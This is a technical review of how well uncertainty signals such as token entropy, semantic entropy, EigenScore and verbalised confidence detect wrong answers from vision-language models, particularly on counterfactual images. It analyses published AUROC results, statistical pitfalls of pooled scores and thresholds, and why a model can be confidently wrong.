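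A mistake repeats across samples more often when the model gives it a higher probability. If a model gives the wrong answer "mouse" a probability of 0.95, the chance that ten independent samples all say "mouse" is about 60%. At a probability of 0.99, it is about 90%. Lowering the temperature makes repetition more likely. At a temperature of 0.5, which Chen and colleagues used, probabilities of 0.95 for "mouse", 0.03 for "rat" and 0.02 for "hamster" become 0.9986, 0.0010 and 0.0004. The chance that all ten samples say "mouse" then rises from about 60% to about 99%.

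For a one-token answer, repeated sampling adds little to what the token probabilities already show. The samples are random draws from the distribution that token entropy measures directly, so semantic entropy is a rough estimate of token entropy with synonyms merged. Sampling adds more when the model writes a longer answer or reasons first, because samples that differ early can reach different conclusions. Even then, every sample comes from the same image and question, so whatever makes the question misleading is present each time. Some methods therefore change the image or the question between samples.

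*Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) derives the same limit theoretically by dividing uncertainty about meaning into two parts. Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread of meanings that a given model produces. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which model is right, and disagreement within an ensemble is a sign of it. Semantic entropy equals the aleatoric part, so it leaves out the epistemic part.

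*Kernel Token Contradiction* uses the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" differently. It counts harmless variation in the output as aleatoric uncertainty, defines epistemic uncertainty as a lack of knowledge, and treats accounting for meaning as a way to isolate the epistemic kind. Under either definition, a single model that gives nearly all its probability to one wrong answer has almost no semantic entropy.

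### Feature clipping

Chen and colleagues proposed feature clipping to address consistent errors. They noticed that the second-to-last layer of LLaMA-7B often contains a few extreme values, and suspected that these make the model more likely to repeat one answer with too much confidence. In the four questions they present, the hidden states had an average of 13 or 15 extreme values when the model kept repeating an answer, and 2 or 3 when its answers varied. These selected examples are suggestive but can't establish the cause.

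Clipping keeps each hidden-state value within a normal range while the model generates its answers. The program stores the hidden states of 3,000 recent tokens and finds the cut-offs for the highest and lowest 0.2% of values at each position in the vector. It replaces any value beyond a cut-off with the cut-off. This changes the probabilities of the next token, which may change the sampled answers. Clipping can affect EigenScore only through those changes in the answers, because EigenScore takes its embeddings from the middle layer, before the clipping happens.

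Clipping raised EigenScore's AUROC slightly, by 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points in four combinations of model and question set. It also helped other methods that compare samples, by up to 1.8 points.

Chen and colleagues give three examples of how clipping affects a repeated answer. The table shows the scores in natural logarithms, with −4.01 as the threshold for a warning.

| Question | Repeated answer | Reference answer | Score before clipping | Score after clipping |
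|---|---|---|---|---|
| What are the top five wine-producing states? | California | Washington | −5.58 | −3.03 |
| Who are you in *Assassin's Creed 4*? | Edward Kenway | Third-person perspective | −6.15 | −3.87 |
| Who sang on "The Great Gig in the Sky"? | Freddie Mercury | Clare Torry | −6.05 | −5.49 |

The first two count as successes, because clipping made the answers vary and moved the scores above the threshold. But the labels are doubtful, because the model's original answers were reasonable. California produces more wine than any other American state, so it belongs in the top five at least as much as Washington does. Edward Kenway is the character the player controls in that game, and "third-person perspective" doesn't answer the question.

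Of the three, only the song had a repeated answer that was plainly wrong. After clipping, one of the ten sampled answers was Clare Torry and the other nine were still Freddie Mercury. The score rose by about the difference between the first two rows of the ten-answer table but stayed well below the threshold.

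## How well do the signals work on ordinary images?

General benchmarks use images that weren't chosen to contradict expectations. Most of the signals do better than guessing on these images, but their ranking changes with answer length, model size and how researchers compute the scores. Seifi and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing twelve open models from the InternVL and Qwen-VL families, with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Park and colleagues tested only four models, but their comparison includes EigenScore, and some of their results are much worse.

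### Short, medium and long answers

Seifi and colleagues used five benchmarks and grouped the answers by length. The short answers came from two multiple-choice tests, ScienceQA and MMMU, and from the 218 questions of MM-Vet. For MM-Vet, they asked the models to give only a final answer. The sentence-length answers came from 200 questions taken from FSVQA, a test that requires complete sentences. The long answers came from the 60 open-ended tasks of LLaVA-Bench and from MM-Vet again, this time with an instruction to answer in detail. The models answered at a temperature of 0.1, and GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference answer.

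The table gives the average AUROC in per cent. Maximum entropy is the highest token entropy in the answer, and P(true) is the probability that the model assigns to "true" when asked whether its own answer is true. The number of runs includes the one that produces the answer.

| Signal | Runs of the model | Short | Sentence | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalised confidence | 1 | 58 | 62 | 61 |
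| Maximum entropy, temperature 0.1 | 1 | 62 | 60 | 56 |
| Maximum entropy, temperature 1 | 2 | 75 | 64 | 57 |
| P(true) | 2 | 69 | 72 | 72 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 11 | 73 | 64 | 72 |
| Kernel Language Entropy, ten samples | 11 | 76 | 68 | 74 |

Kernel Language Entropy did best on short and long answers, and P(true) did best on sentence-length answers. On short answers, maximum entropy at a temperature of 1 came within a point of the best score with two runs instead of eleven. Seifi and colleagues suggest that P(true) works well on FSVQA because each question asks about one fact, so a single true-or-false judgement covers the whole answer.

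Verbalised confidence was among the weakest signals. About 81% of the figures the models stated were the maximum, whether or not the answer was correct, and 10% of responses contained no figure the software could read. P(true) also relies on the model's assessment of its own answer, but it averaged 71% over all the tests, against 60% for verbalised confidence. This may be partly because P(true) has the model assess a finished answer, whereas these models stated their confidence in the same response as the answer.

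The three groups contain different questions, so length may not be the only cause of the differences. MM-Vet allows a fairer comparison, because the models answered the same questions briefly and at length. Their accuracy hardly changed (55.4% and 54.6%), but the AUROC of maximum entropy fell from 74% for short answers to 57% for long ones, probably because the most uncertain token in a long answer was often unimportant. P(true) rose from 63% to 73%, perhaps because a one-word answer gives the model little to assess. Kernel Language Entropy fell from 81% to 75% but remained the highest.

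The researchers stopped every answer at 170 tokens, and the Qwen3-VL models reached that limit on almost all the long-answer questions, so some long answers were incomplete. GPT-4o may have marked some of these wrong because the conclusion was missing. A model may be confident in an answer that was cut off, so these errors could make any of the signals look worse.

### What raising the temperature changed

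On ScienceQA alone, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1 increased the AUROC of maximum entropy from 59% to 79%. A low temperature pushes most entropies towards zero, and Seifi and colleagues made this worse by computing entropy after removing the least likely tokens. Before each draw, their software kept only the most likely tokens that together held 90% of the probability, a common setting called top-p.

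In the invented example of the horse eating cheese, the model gives "horse" 50%, "mouse" 40% and "donkey" 10%. A temperature of 0.1 raises "horse" to just over 90%, so the filter discards the other two and the entropy is zero. Without the filter, it would be 0.32. A model that gives "mouse" 40% therefore gets the same score as one that gives "horse" 100%. At a temperature of 1, the filter keeps both "horse" and "mouse", and the entropy is about 0.69.

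Part of the gain from the higher temperature may therefore appear only in software that measures entropy after filtering. The filter also discards information at a temperature of 1, because any token with a probability of 90% or more gets zero entropy, whether its probability was 91% or 99.9%. Entropy from the unfiltered probabilities might do better than the 75% in the table.

### Why multiple-choice answers agree

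Semantic entropy had little disagreement to measure on the multiple-choice tests, because ten samples formed only one or two groups on average. The main cause seems to be the small number of possible answers, which is two to four on ScienceQA and up to nine on MMMU. ScienceQA is also easy for these models, which got 85% of it right, and a model that assigns high probability to a correct answer should repeat it. Seifi and colleagues describe the small number of groups as a weakness of semantic methods on short answers, but the short answers to MM-Vet formed slightly more groups than the long ones.

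The top-p filter probably increased the agreement among samples, since it applied to them too. If a model gave option B a probability of 90% or more, the filter removed every other option, so all ten samples were B. Semantic entropy still scored 79% on ScienceQA, the same as maximum entropy at a temperature of 1, because the model was often wrong on the questions where its samples disagreed.

Free-form answers can cause the opposite problem. If the samples for most questions fall into many groups, semantic entropy is high for nearly every question and separates them poorly. Kernel Language Entropy takes partial agreement between samples into account, which probably explains why it scored 81% on the short version of MM-Vet while semantic entropy scored 71%.

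When Seifi and colleagues removed the answer options from ScienceQA and MMMU, so that models had to write their own answers, the score for semantic entropy rose from 74% to 80% and the score for Kernel Language Entropy from 73% to 81%. Maximum entropy rose less, from 76% to 79%. Accuracy also fell from 65% to 36%, so the models were making different errors as well as wording their answers more freely.

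### Larger models judge their answers better

P(true) was the only one of the three leading signals that clearly improved with model size. Its average AUROC was 66% for the models with 2 billion parameters, 71% for those with 7 or 8 billion and 75% for those with 26 to 72 billion. Kernel Language Entropy stayed between 73% and 75%, and maximum entropy stayed at 67% or 68%. On long answers from the largest models, P(true) reached 76% with two runs, while Kernel Language Entropy reached 72% with eleven.

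Seifi and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at detecting their own errors. In one of their examples, Qwen3-VL-32B was asked whether a door was made of wool or metal and chose the wrong option. The entropy was zero and all ten samples agreed, but when the model was shown its answer again, it gave almost no probability to "true". The researchers picked this example to show an error that entropy missed, so it doesn't indicate how often P(true) catches such errors.

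Verbalised confidence didn't improve with model size in the same way. The largest models still gave the maximum confidence in 74% to 89% of readable responses, so their stated percentages didn't reliably indicate when they were wrong.

### How many questions could a system answer?

A system that declines uncertain questions needs a signal that ranks right answers above wrong ones. Seifi and colleagues measured how well signals do this using coverage at 20% risk, the largest share of questions a system can answer with at most 20% of those answers wrong.

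Even a perfect signal can't correct the model's mistakes, so there is a limit to how many questions the system can answer at a given risk. Suppose a model gets 62 of 100 questions right, and up to 20% of the answers the system gives may be wrong. With a perfect signal, the system can give all 62 right answers first, then add wrong ones until it reaches that limit. This happens at about 78 answers, since 62 is 80% of 77.5. In general, the system can answer at most a/(1 − r) of the questions, where a is the model's accuracy and r is the permitted risk, or all of them if a is at least 1 − r.

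| Answer length | Average accuracy (%) | Limit with a perfect signal (%) | Best coverage achieved (%) | Signal | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 62 | 78 | 51 | Kernel Language Entropy | 11 |
| Sentence | 69 | 86 | 65 | P(true) | 2 |
| Long | 56 | 70 | 36 | P(true) | 2 |

Seifi and colleagues conclude that no method is ready for safe deployment. Their conclusion is a judgement, since they don't say how much coverage would be enough, but the 20% error limit is lenient. A medical system that gave one wrong answer in five would be unacceptable for most purposes, and a stricter limit could only reduce coverage.

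Average coverage for short answers differed widely between tests. Most models got more than 80% of ScienceQA right, so they could answer every question without a signal and still not exceed the error limit. On MMMU, where average accuracy was 46%, no signal achieved an average coverage above 20%, although a perfect one would have reached 57%. Accuracy also explains why coverage depended more on the model than on the signal. Average coverage ranged from 20% to 61% across models and from 17% to 46% across signals. AUROC depended more on the signal than on the model.

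The signals fall short of the limit because of confident errors, which none of them ranked as uncertain. Converting the scores into calibrated probabilities doesn't close the gap, because if a wrong answer had a lower uncertainty score than a right one, the conversion never ranks the wrong answer as more uncertain.

Combining signals helped with ranking but much less with coverage. Seifi and colleagues built a system that used maximum entropy at a temperature of 1 for answers of up to five words and P(true) for longer ones. It averaged an AUROC of 74% and a coverage of 48% with two runs, about the same as Kernel Language Entropy (74% and 46%) with eleven. They then ran the model a third time, allowing it to answer "unknown", and flagged every question it answered that way. The AUROC rose to 79%, but coverage stayed at 48% because the extra flags lowered the ranking of doubtful answers without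 affecting the confident errors that limit coverage.

### Scores near chance on ordinary images

Park and colleagues compared signals on three general tests, MM-Vet, VisualCoT and CVBench. They used 1,500 examples from VisualCoT, which has free-form questions about documents, charts, photographs and other images. CVBench has 2,638 multiple-choice questions on topics such as the number of objects and their distance from the camera. The table shows AUROC in per cent. It includes perplexity, which is calculated from the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, because the researchers didn't report token entropy for these tests.

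| Model | Test | Perplexity | Verbalised confidence | EigenScore | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | MM-Vet | 79.3 | 71.7 | 78.2 | 81.3 |
| | VisualCoT | 56.2 | 49.9 | 74.7 | 75.1 |
| | CVBench | 60.3 | 57.6 | 65.8 | 70.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | MM-Vet | 81.3 | 67.2 | 85.1 | 86.4 |
| | VisualCoT | 63.7 | 54.4 | 75.5 | 75.7 |
| | CVBench | 64.6 | 55.4 | 58.1 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MM-Vet | 76.6 | 51.9 | 60.8 | 60.1 |
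| | VisualCoT | 56.0 | 54.7 | 51.1 | 53.3 |
| | CVBench | 64.8 | 56.3 | 50.9 | 50.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | MM-Vet | 67.5 | 59.4 | 64.1 | 70.4 |
| | VisualCoT | 62.3 | 54.7 | 74.5 | 66.3 |
| | CVBench | 66.4 | 60.1 | 61.0 | 73.7 |

Semantic entropy was the best of these four signals for both LLaVA models on every test, but it scored only 50.9% to 60.1% with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A score near 50% on counterfactual images therefore can't be attributed to those images unless the same signal scores higher on ordinary images with the same model.

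The two studies share one model and one test, InternVL3.5-8B on MM-Vet. Park and colleagues report 70.4% for semantic entropy. With five samples, Seifi and colleagues found 60% when they asked for short answers and 68% when they asked for long ones. A change in the instructions can evidently shift the score by several points, and with 218 questions, some of the difference may be random. Neither the instructions nor random variation is likely to explain the chance-level scores on the 2,638 questions of CVBench.

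The Qwen family doesn't seem unsuited to semantic entropy either. Seifi and colleagues didn't test Qwen2.5-VL, but on ScienceQA semantic entropy scored 84% with Qwen2-VL-7B, from the previous generation, and 74% with Qwen3-VL-8B, from the next. ScienceQA is multiple-choice like CVBench, so these results also suggest that the answer format doesn't explain the low scores with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which were low on free-form questions too.

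The studies labelled answers differently. Park and colleagues used GPT-5 to label free-form answers but required an exact match on CVBench, which can mark a right answer wrong if the model phrases it unexpectedly. Seifi and colleagues accepted answers in different formats. Stricter marking could lower the scores, but it would affect every signal in a row of the table. On the same labels, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, perplexity scored 64.8% on CVBench and 76.6% on MM-Vet, while semantic entropy scored 50.9% and 60.1%.

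Poor grouping of the answers by meaning is also unlikely to be the cause, because EigenScore doesn't group answers and did about as badly. Both signals compare repeated samples, but Park and colleagues don't state how many samples they drew for semantic entropy or at what temperature. The number probably matters little, since Seifi and colleagues found that increasing the samples from five to twenty changed the AUROC by no more than two points. But if the temperature was so low that the samples were almost always identical, both signals would give most questions nearly the same score and do little better than guessing.

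VL-Uncertainty, Zhang and colleagues' method, offers some support for this explanation. It alters the image and rewords the question between samples, so the answers can differ even at a low temperature. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B on CVBench, it scored 69.7%, almost 19 points more than semantic entropy. In Seifi and colleagues' comparison, which drew samples for semantic entropy at a temperature of 1, both methods averaged 71%.

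However, Park and colleagues report 74.0% for semantic entropy with the same Qwen model on HallusionBench, the set of original and edited charts, maps and illusions. That score would be impossible if the model's samples always agreed. Park and colleagues may have used other settings for this experiment, or the model's answers may vary more on these questions. Reporting the share of questions on which all samples were identical, for each test, would show which explanation is right.

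## What happens to the four signals when the image is counterfactual?

All four signals get worse at separating wrong answers from right ones when the image is counterfactual, and token entropy does no better than guessing. The main evidence is a small pilot study by Park and colleagues, who asked a model the same questions about factual and counterfactual images.

### The same questions with two kinds of image

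Park and colleagues used 600 items from ViLP, the benchmark whose questions strongly suggest a one-word answer. Each of its 300 questions appears twice, once with a factual image and once with a counterfactual one.

The pilot study used LLaVA-1.5-7B. For verbalised confidence, the model received a second prompt containing the question, its own answer and a request for a single number from 0 to 100.

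The researchers then computed AUROC separately for each kind of image. They report that all four signals did substantially worse on the counterfactual images, and give the size of the drop for two of them, 40.9% for entropy and 26.0% for EigenScore. In a later experiment, they give the actual AUROC of entropy for this model and for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Model | Factual (%) | Counterfactual (%) | Fall in points | Relative fall (%) |
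|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 83.2 | 48.4 | 34.8 | 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.4 | 44.5 | 23.9 | 34.9 |

The stated fall of 40.9% must be relative, because a fall of 40.9 points from 83.2% would leave 42.3%. The stated fall still differs slightly from the 41.8% in the table, perhaps because the experiments were run separately. EigenScore's 26.0% fall is probably relative too, in which case its AUROC fell by fewer than 26 points.

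Park and colleagues don't say which of ViLP's two counterfactual images they used for each question. Long and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, always used the third image in each set for their own ViLP experiments. It is also unclear whether Park and colleagues' questions included the distractor fact, which lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's counterfactual accuracy by eight points in the original tests. These choices could change the size of the fall, but they can't explain it, because the prompts were the same for both kinds of image.

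### Is 48.4% different from guessing?

An AUROC based on 300 answers is only an estimate. Its standard error describes how much the score would typically vary if the researchers repeated the test with other questions of the same kind. For a signal that does no better than guessing, and ignoring ties, the standard error is

SE = √((m + n + 1) / (12mn)),

where m is the number of right answers and n the number of wrong ones.

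Park and colleagues don't report how many answers were right and wrong for the counterfactual images, but 100 right and 200 wrong is a reasonable assumption for LLaVA-1.5-7B. At the accuracies Luo and colleagues measured, the model would get 89 out of 300 right with the distractor fact and 113 without it. Assuming 100 right and 200 wrong, the standard error is √(301/240,000), or about 3.5 percentage points. Guessing would usually score between 43% and 57%, which is within two standard errors of 50%.

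The 48.4% for LLaVA-1.5-7B is well inside that range, and so is the 44.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose standard error would be similar even if half its answers were right. Neither score is good evidence that wrong answers tend to have lower entropy than right ones, and neither rules out a slight ability to detect errors, such as a true AUROC of 53%.

The assumption of 100 right answers may be too high. Elsewhere in their paper, Park and colleagues put the ratio of right to wrong answers on ViLP at about 2:3 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, or 240 right answers out of 600. If about 200 of those were on factual items, as the model's published accuracy suggests, only about 40 were on counterfactual ones, and the standard error would be about 5 points. Park and colleagues averaged their results over three random seeds, but this doesn't reduce the uncertainty from having only 300 questions.

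The drop between the two kinds of image is much too large to be due to chance. LLaVA-1.5-7B's drop of 34.8 points is about six times its standard error, even with only 40 correct answers on counterfactual images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's drop of 23.9 points is about four times its standard error, assuming the model was about as accurate as its predecessor, Qwen2-VL-7B.

### One score per signal for four models

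Park and colleagues also give each signal a single score for ViLP, covering both kinds of image, and they do this for four models. As on the general tests, they report perplexity here instead of token entropy. For comparison, they include VL-Uncertainty and three detectors that use the network's internals:

- Chain-of-Embeddings measures how the hidden states change from one layer of the network to the next.
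- SVAR adds up the attention from the answer's tokens to the image, where attention is the weight that the network gives to each part of its input.
- Contextual Lens finds the image patch whose hidden state is most similar to the average hidden state of the answer.

The table shows AUROC in per cent.

| Signal | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
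| Perplexity | 54.6 | 54.2 | 55.0 | 55.3 |
| Verbalised confidence | 56.3 | 52.4 | 55.3 | 48.7 |
| EigenScore | 63.2 | 61.1 | 53.0 | 59.3 |
| Semantic entropy | 63.7 | 63.5 | 52.0 | 64.2 |
| VL-Uncertainty | 55.6 | 58.6 | 57.9 | 67.4 |
| Chain-of-Embeddings | 52.0 | 60.5 | 47.4 | 50.1 |
| SVAR | 50.6 | 48.3 | 49.6 | 51.6 |
| Contextual Lens | 56.7 | 60.4 | 61.3 | 51.3 |

Semantic entropy scored lower on ViLP than on any of the three general tests for both LLaVA models and for InternVL3.5-8B. The largest gaps were between ViLP and MM-Vet for the LLaVA models, at about 18 and 23 points. Perplexity also scored lower on ViLP than on every general test for all four models, although the gap between ViLP and VisualCoT was less than two points for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

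The results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B are harder to interpret because semantic entropy and EigenScore were already close to chance on two of the three general tests. Their low scores on ViLP may therefore have little to do with counterfactual images. For every model, verbalised confidence was also weak on most of the general tests.

SVAR and Contextual Lens both relate the answer to the image, but SVAR performed close to chance with every model. High attention to the image evidently doesn't mean the answer is right. Contextual Lens did best of the eight with Qwen2.5-VL-7B but scored only 51.3% with InternVL3.5-8B.

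### What a single score can hide

A single score for both kinds of image can be misleading. The usual method pools all the answers and compares every wrong answer with every right one. Suppose a model gets 240 of 300 factual items right and 90 of 300 counterfactual items right (invented figures). Its 270 wrong answers and 330 right ones form 89,100 pairs.

Suppose a signal is 1 for every counterfactual image and 0 for every factual one, perhaps because strange pictures raise it. All the scores within each group are tied, so the AUROC is 50% for each group, but it is quite different when the groups are pooled.

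| Image for the wrong answer | Image for the right answer | Pairs | Which has the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Factual | 210 × 240 = 50,400 | Wrong answer |
| Counterfactual | Counterfactual | 210 × 90 = 18,900 | Tie |
| Factual | Factual | 60 × 240 = 14,400 | Tie |
| Factual | Counterfactual | 60 × 90 = 5,400 | Right answer |

Counting ties as half, the pooled AUROC is (50,400 + 16,650) / 89,100, or about 75%, which would be respectable on ordinary images. The signal has some use because answers about counterfactual images are wrong more often, but it can't separate right answers from wrong ones within either group. A detector based on it would flag all 90 right counterfactual answers along with the 210 wrong ones, and it would miss all 60 errors on factual images.

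Pooling can also make a good signal look bad. A signal that scored every wrong answer above every right answer within each group would have an AUROC of 100% in each. If it also scored every counterfactual answer below every factual one, its pooled AUROC would be only 43%, because the 210 wrong counterfactual answers would score below the 240 right factual ones.

In this example, only 37% of the pairs compare two answers from the same group, so the pooled score depends mostly on whether the signal is generally higher for one kind of image. The two scores for entropy with LLaVA-1.5-7B are 83.2% and 48.4%. Adding a constant to the entropy of every counterfactual answer would change neither score. But with the same numbers of right and wrong answers as above, the pooled score could be as low as 30% or as high as 80%, depending on the constant.

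Park and colleagues may have avoided this problem, because their overall ViLP scores seem to be averages of the scores for factual and counterfactual images. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, their own detector, which combines entropy with a measure of the image's influence, scored 83.6% on factual images and 70.4% on counterfactual ones. The average is 77.0%, which is the overall score they report. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the scores of 68.1% and 60.1% average 64.1%, which also matches the reported score. They don't explain the calculation, but two exact matches are unlikely to be a coincidence.

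An average has a different drawback: success on one kind of image can hide failure on the other. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, entropy did no better than guessing on counterfactual images, yet its scores on the two kinds of image average 65.8%, higher than any score for that model in the table of eight detectors.

If the ViLP scores are averages, EigenScore's 63.2% and its relative fall of 26.0% would mean it scored roughly 73% on factual images and 54% on counterfactual ones, the latter also close to guessing. Its fall looks smaller than entropy's partly because it started from a lower score.

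### Using a threshold chosen on factual images

Developers will probably choose a detector's threshold by testing it on ordinary images, most of which are factual. Suppose again that a model gets 240 of 300 factual items right, and that the chosen threshold flags 45 of the 60 wrong answers and 48 of the 240 right ones. The system withholds the flagged answers and gives the other 207. Only 15 of those are wrong, which cuts the error rate from 20% to about 7%.

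On the 300 counterfactual images, 210 of the model's answers are wrong. If the signal is unrelated to correctness there, the threshold flags about the same share of right answers as wrong ones. That share depends on how high the signal generally is on these images, which the AUROC doesn't measure.

| Share of answers flagged | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Answers given | Wrong answers given |
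|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 42 | 18 | 240 | 168 (70%) |
| 50% | 105 | 45 | 150 | 105 (70%) |
| 80% | 168 | 72 | 60 | 42 (70%) |

Flagging more answers means fewer wrong ones reach the user, but in every row 70% of the answers that do reach the user are wrong, the same as without a detector. Choosing a new threshold on counterfactual images could therefore make the system decline to answer more often, but would not lower the error rate among the answers it gives.

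If counterfactual images are rare, the problem may be hard to see in the overall results. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 images are counterfactual and the threshold flags 20% of the answers about them. The error rate among all answers given rises from about 7% to 11%, which a developer might attribute to slightly harder questions, even though 28 of the 40 answers given about counterfactual images are wrong.

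Park and colleagues don't report what share of counterfactual answers a threshold would flag. They show one example in which the entropy of a wrong answer was below the threshold, so an entropy detector would have accepted it.

*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) gives some idea of how often models are confident and wrong. For each model and benchmark, the study took the fifth of answers least sensitive to the image. It then counted the wrong answers in which the model's confidence, based on its output probabilities, was above its median for the benchmark. On HallusionBench, which includes edited charts, maps and illusions, these confident errors made up 25% to 30% of the group for most models. On POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph, they made up 5% to 15%.

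Much of this difference may reflect how hard the questions are. LLaVA-NeXT, which had the largest share of confident errors, got only 42% of HallusionBench right. If its confidence were unrelated to correctness, about half of its wrong answers, or 29% of all its answers, would have above-median confidence. An almost useless confidence score would therefore produce a share of 25% to 30% on such a hard benchmark, even if the model were not especially confident when wrong.

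### Results from other studies

Huy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) come closest to a replication in *Visual Semantic Entropy*. They tested three of the four signals on all 900 ViLP items, two thirds of which are counterfactual, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma3-4B, a small open model from Google. They also tested both models on VLMBias, the benchmark of five-legged animals and altered logos, and on ordinary images. The table shows AUROC in per cent. The A-OKVQA questions are about ordinary images and require general knowledge.

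| Model | Signal | A-OKVQA | MM-Vet | ViLP | VLMBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Token entropy | 62.5 | 68.7 | 50.7 | 53.7 |
| | Verbalised confidence | 63.5 | 59.5 | 52.1 | 72.2 |
| | Semantic entropy | 70.2 | 71.6 | 53.5 | 72.8 |
| Gemma3-4B | Token entropy | 53.0 | 60.7 | 52.8 | 69.4 |
| | Verbalised confidence | 65.4 | 59.8 | 50.3 | 60.0 |
| | Semantic entropy | 73.2 | 72.2 | 66.0 | 70.0 |

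Semantic entropy can work with Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ordinary images. On MM-Vet, Huy and colleagues measured 71.6% for it with ten samples drawn at a temperature of 1, while Park and colleagues measured 60.1%. The earlier low scores may have come from samples that varied too little. The score of 53.5% on ViLP is therefore better evidence than Park and colleagues' 52.0% that the signal fails on that benchmark.

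Huy and colleagues don't give separate scores for factual and counterfactual images, so the problem with pooling may affect their results. Semantic entropy's 66.0% with Gemma3-4B is clearly better than guessing, but a signal could score nearly as high without separating right answers from wrong ones in either group. For example, if the model got 75% of the factual items and 45% of the counterfactual ones right (again, invented figures), a signal that was merely higher for counterfactual images could score about 63%.

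They also describe ViLP's counterfactual images as visually ambiguous. This is questionable, because people answered almost all the items correctly in Luo and colleagues' test.

Counterfactual images don't always make uncertainty signals worse at detecting errors. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, verbalised confidence did better on VLMBias than on either set of ordinary images, and semantic entropy did slightly better. One possible reason is that VLMBias mixes tasks of very different difficulty. In the original tests, models did far better on the optical illusions than on the other tasks. A signal that showed less uncertainty on the illusion questions would get a good pooled score even if it couldn't detect errors within any task. Huy and colleagues don't report results by task, so it is also possible that the signals do detect some counting errors.

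HallusionBench is another mixed case. On its combination of original and edited images, Park and colleagues found the following AUROCs, in per cent.

| Signal | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 56.4 | 69.4 |
| Verbalised confidence | 49.1 | 57.9 |
| Semantic entropy | 64.3 | 74.0 |

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, perplexity and semantic entropy scored about the same as on ViLP. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, perplexity scored 14 points higher than on ViLP and semantic entropy 22 points higher. Without separate scores for the original and edited images, we can't tell whether the signals detected errors on the edited ones.

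How semantic entropy and EigenScore behave depends largely on whether a model repeats the prior answer in every sample. Sun and colleagues found that when models erred on altered images, they often gave the prior answer, especially in counting and in questions about fashion logos. But this result doesn't show how often a model would give the same wrong answer if sampled again.

*Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) measured this repetition directly on CDH-Bench, a benchmark whose images contradict common sense. If p of the n answers sampled for an item are the prior answer, the chance that k of them, picked at random, are all the prior answer is

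C(p, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The study calls the average of this chance over all items "prior-lock". For an item where nine of ten samples are the prior answer, the chance is 90% with one sample and 20% with eight, so even one different answer in ten makes it likely that eight samples will disagree.

Across three models, going from one sample to eight lowered prior-lock by 14 to 18 points, so sampling does reveal some disagreement on counterfactual images. But if a model gave the prior answer on 50% of items when sampled once, for example, all eight samples would still agree on that answer for 32% to 36% of items, and semantic entropy would miss all of those errors.

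*Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to keep studying the model's internals. It examined captions that mention objects not in the picture, and divided these errors by whether the model would have produced the same word for a blank image. If it would have, that suggests the word came from language rather than the picture. Detectors with access to the model's internals outperformed those without it on the errors attributed to language, but not necessarily on the others. They may still not work well, however, and captioning, unlike ViLP, doesn't involve a question with a prior answer.

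As of October 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the pilot study's comparison of all four signals on another dataset or on models released in 2026. These ViLP experiments used open models from 2023 to 2025 with at most 13 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether the signals fail in the same way for the larger models that many people now use.

CounterCount would be a good dataset for a repeat. The images in its 554 pairs are more closely matched than ViLP's, and Alzahrani and colleagues have already run 16 models on them, including some released in 2026. If a model got about half the counterfactual answers right, the standard error for that model would be about 2.5 points near 50%. Token entropy and EigenScore require access that not every model provides, but researchers could test verbalised confidence and semantic entropy on all 16.

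## Why can a model be confident and wrong about a counterfactual image?

A model can be confident and wrong if its answer probabilities depend almost entirely on the question and the question alone makes the wrong answer very likely. Token entropy and semantic entropy depend only on those probabilities, so both are low in that case. EigenScore and verbalised confidence use other information, so their failure needs a separate explanation.

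### The argument from the answer distribution

Suppose a model answers the same question about a factual picture and a counterfactual one. If it puts nearly all its probability on the prior answer for the factual picture, and its distribution over possible answers is almost the same for the counterfactual picture, it will give the prior answer both times with low entropy. That answer is correct only for the factual picture.

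A standard inequality makes "almost the same" precise. The total variation distance between P and Q is

ε = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|,

where the sum runs over the possible answers a. This is the amount of probability that moves between answers when the picture changes. For small ε, the two entropies differ by at most

ε ln(K − 1) + h(ε), where h(ε) = −ε ln ε − (1 − ε) ln(1 − ε)

and K is the number of possible answers. Suppose there are three possible animals, and replacing the mouse with a horse moves 2% of the probability. The entropy can then change by at most 0.11. In the earlier cheese example, the confident answer "mouse" had an entropy of 0.23, so the entropy for the horse picture could be no higher than 0.34. That is far below the 0.94 of a model torn between "horse" and "mouse".

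The same limit applies to semantic entropy, because merging answers with the same meaning can't increase the distance between P and Q. Estimating the entropy from ten samples adds random variation, which doesn't help tell the two pictures apart.

The argument explains how an error can stay below a detector's threshold, but it doesn't fully explain why entropy's AUROC was close to 50% in Park and colleagues' pilot study, where the right answers were also about counterfactual images. When a model answers correctly about such an image, the picture has usually changed the distribution a great deal. If the right answers had even lower entropy than the wrong ones, entropy would still separate the two well. The AUROC therefore depends on how confident the model is when it gets a counterfactual image right, which the argument doesn't address.

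### What the argument doesn't cover

EigenScore compares hidden states, which can differ between two pictures even when the answer and its probability stay the same. If every sample has the same wording, the score is still low for either picture, but if the wording varies, we can't predict from the argument whether it will be high or low. The argument therefore gives no basis for assuming that the fall in EigenScore's AUROC, which the pilot study observed in one model, would occur in others.

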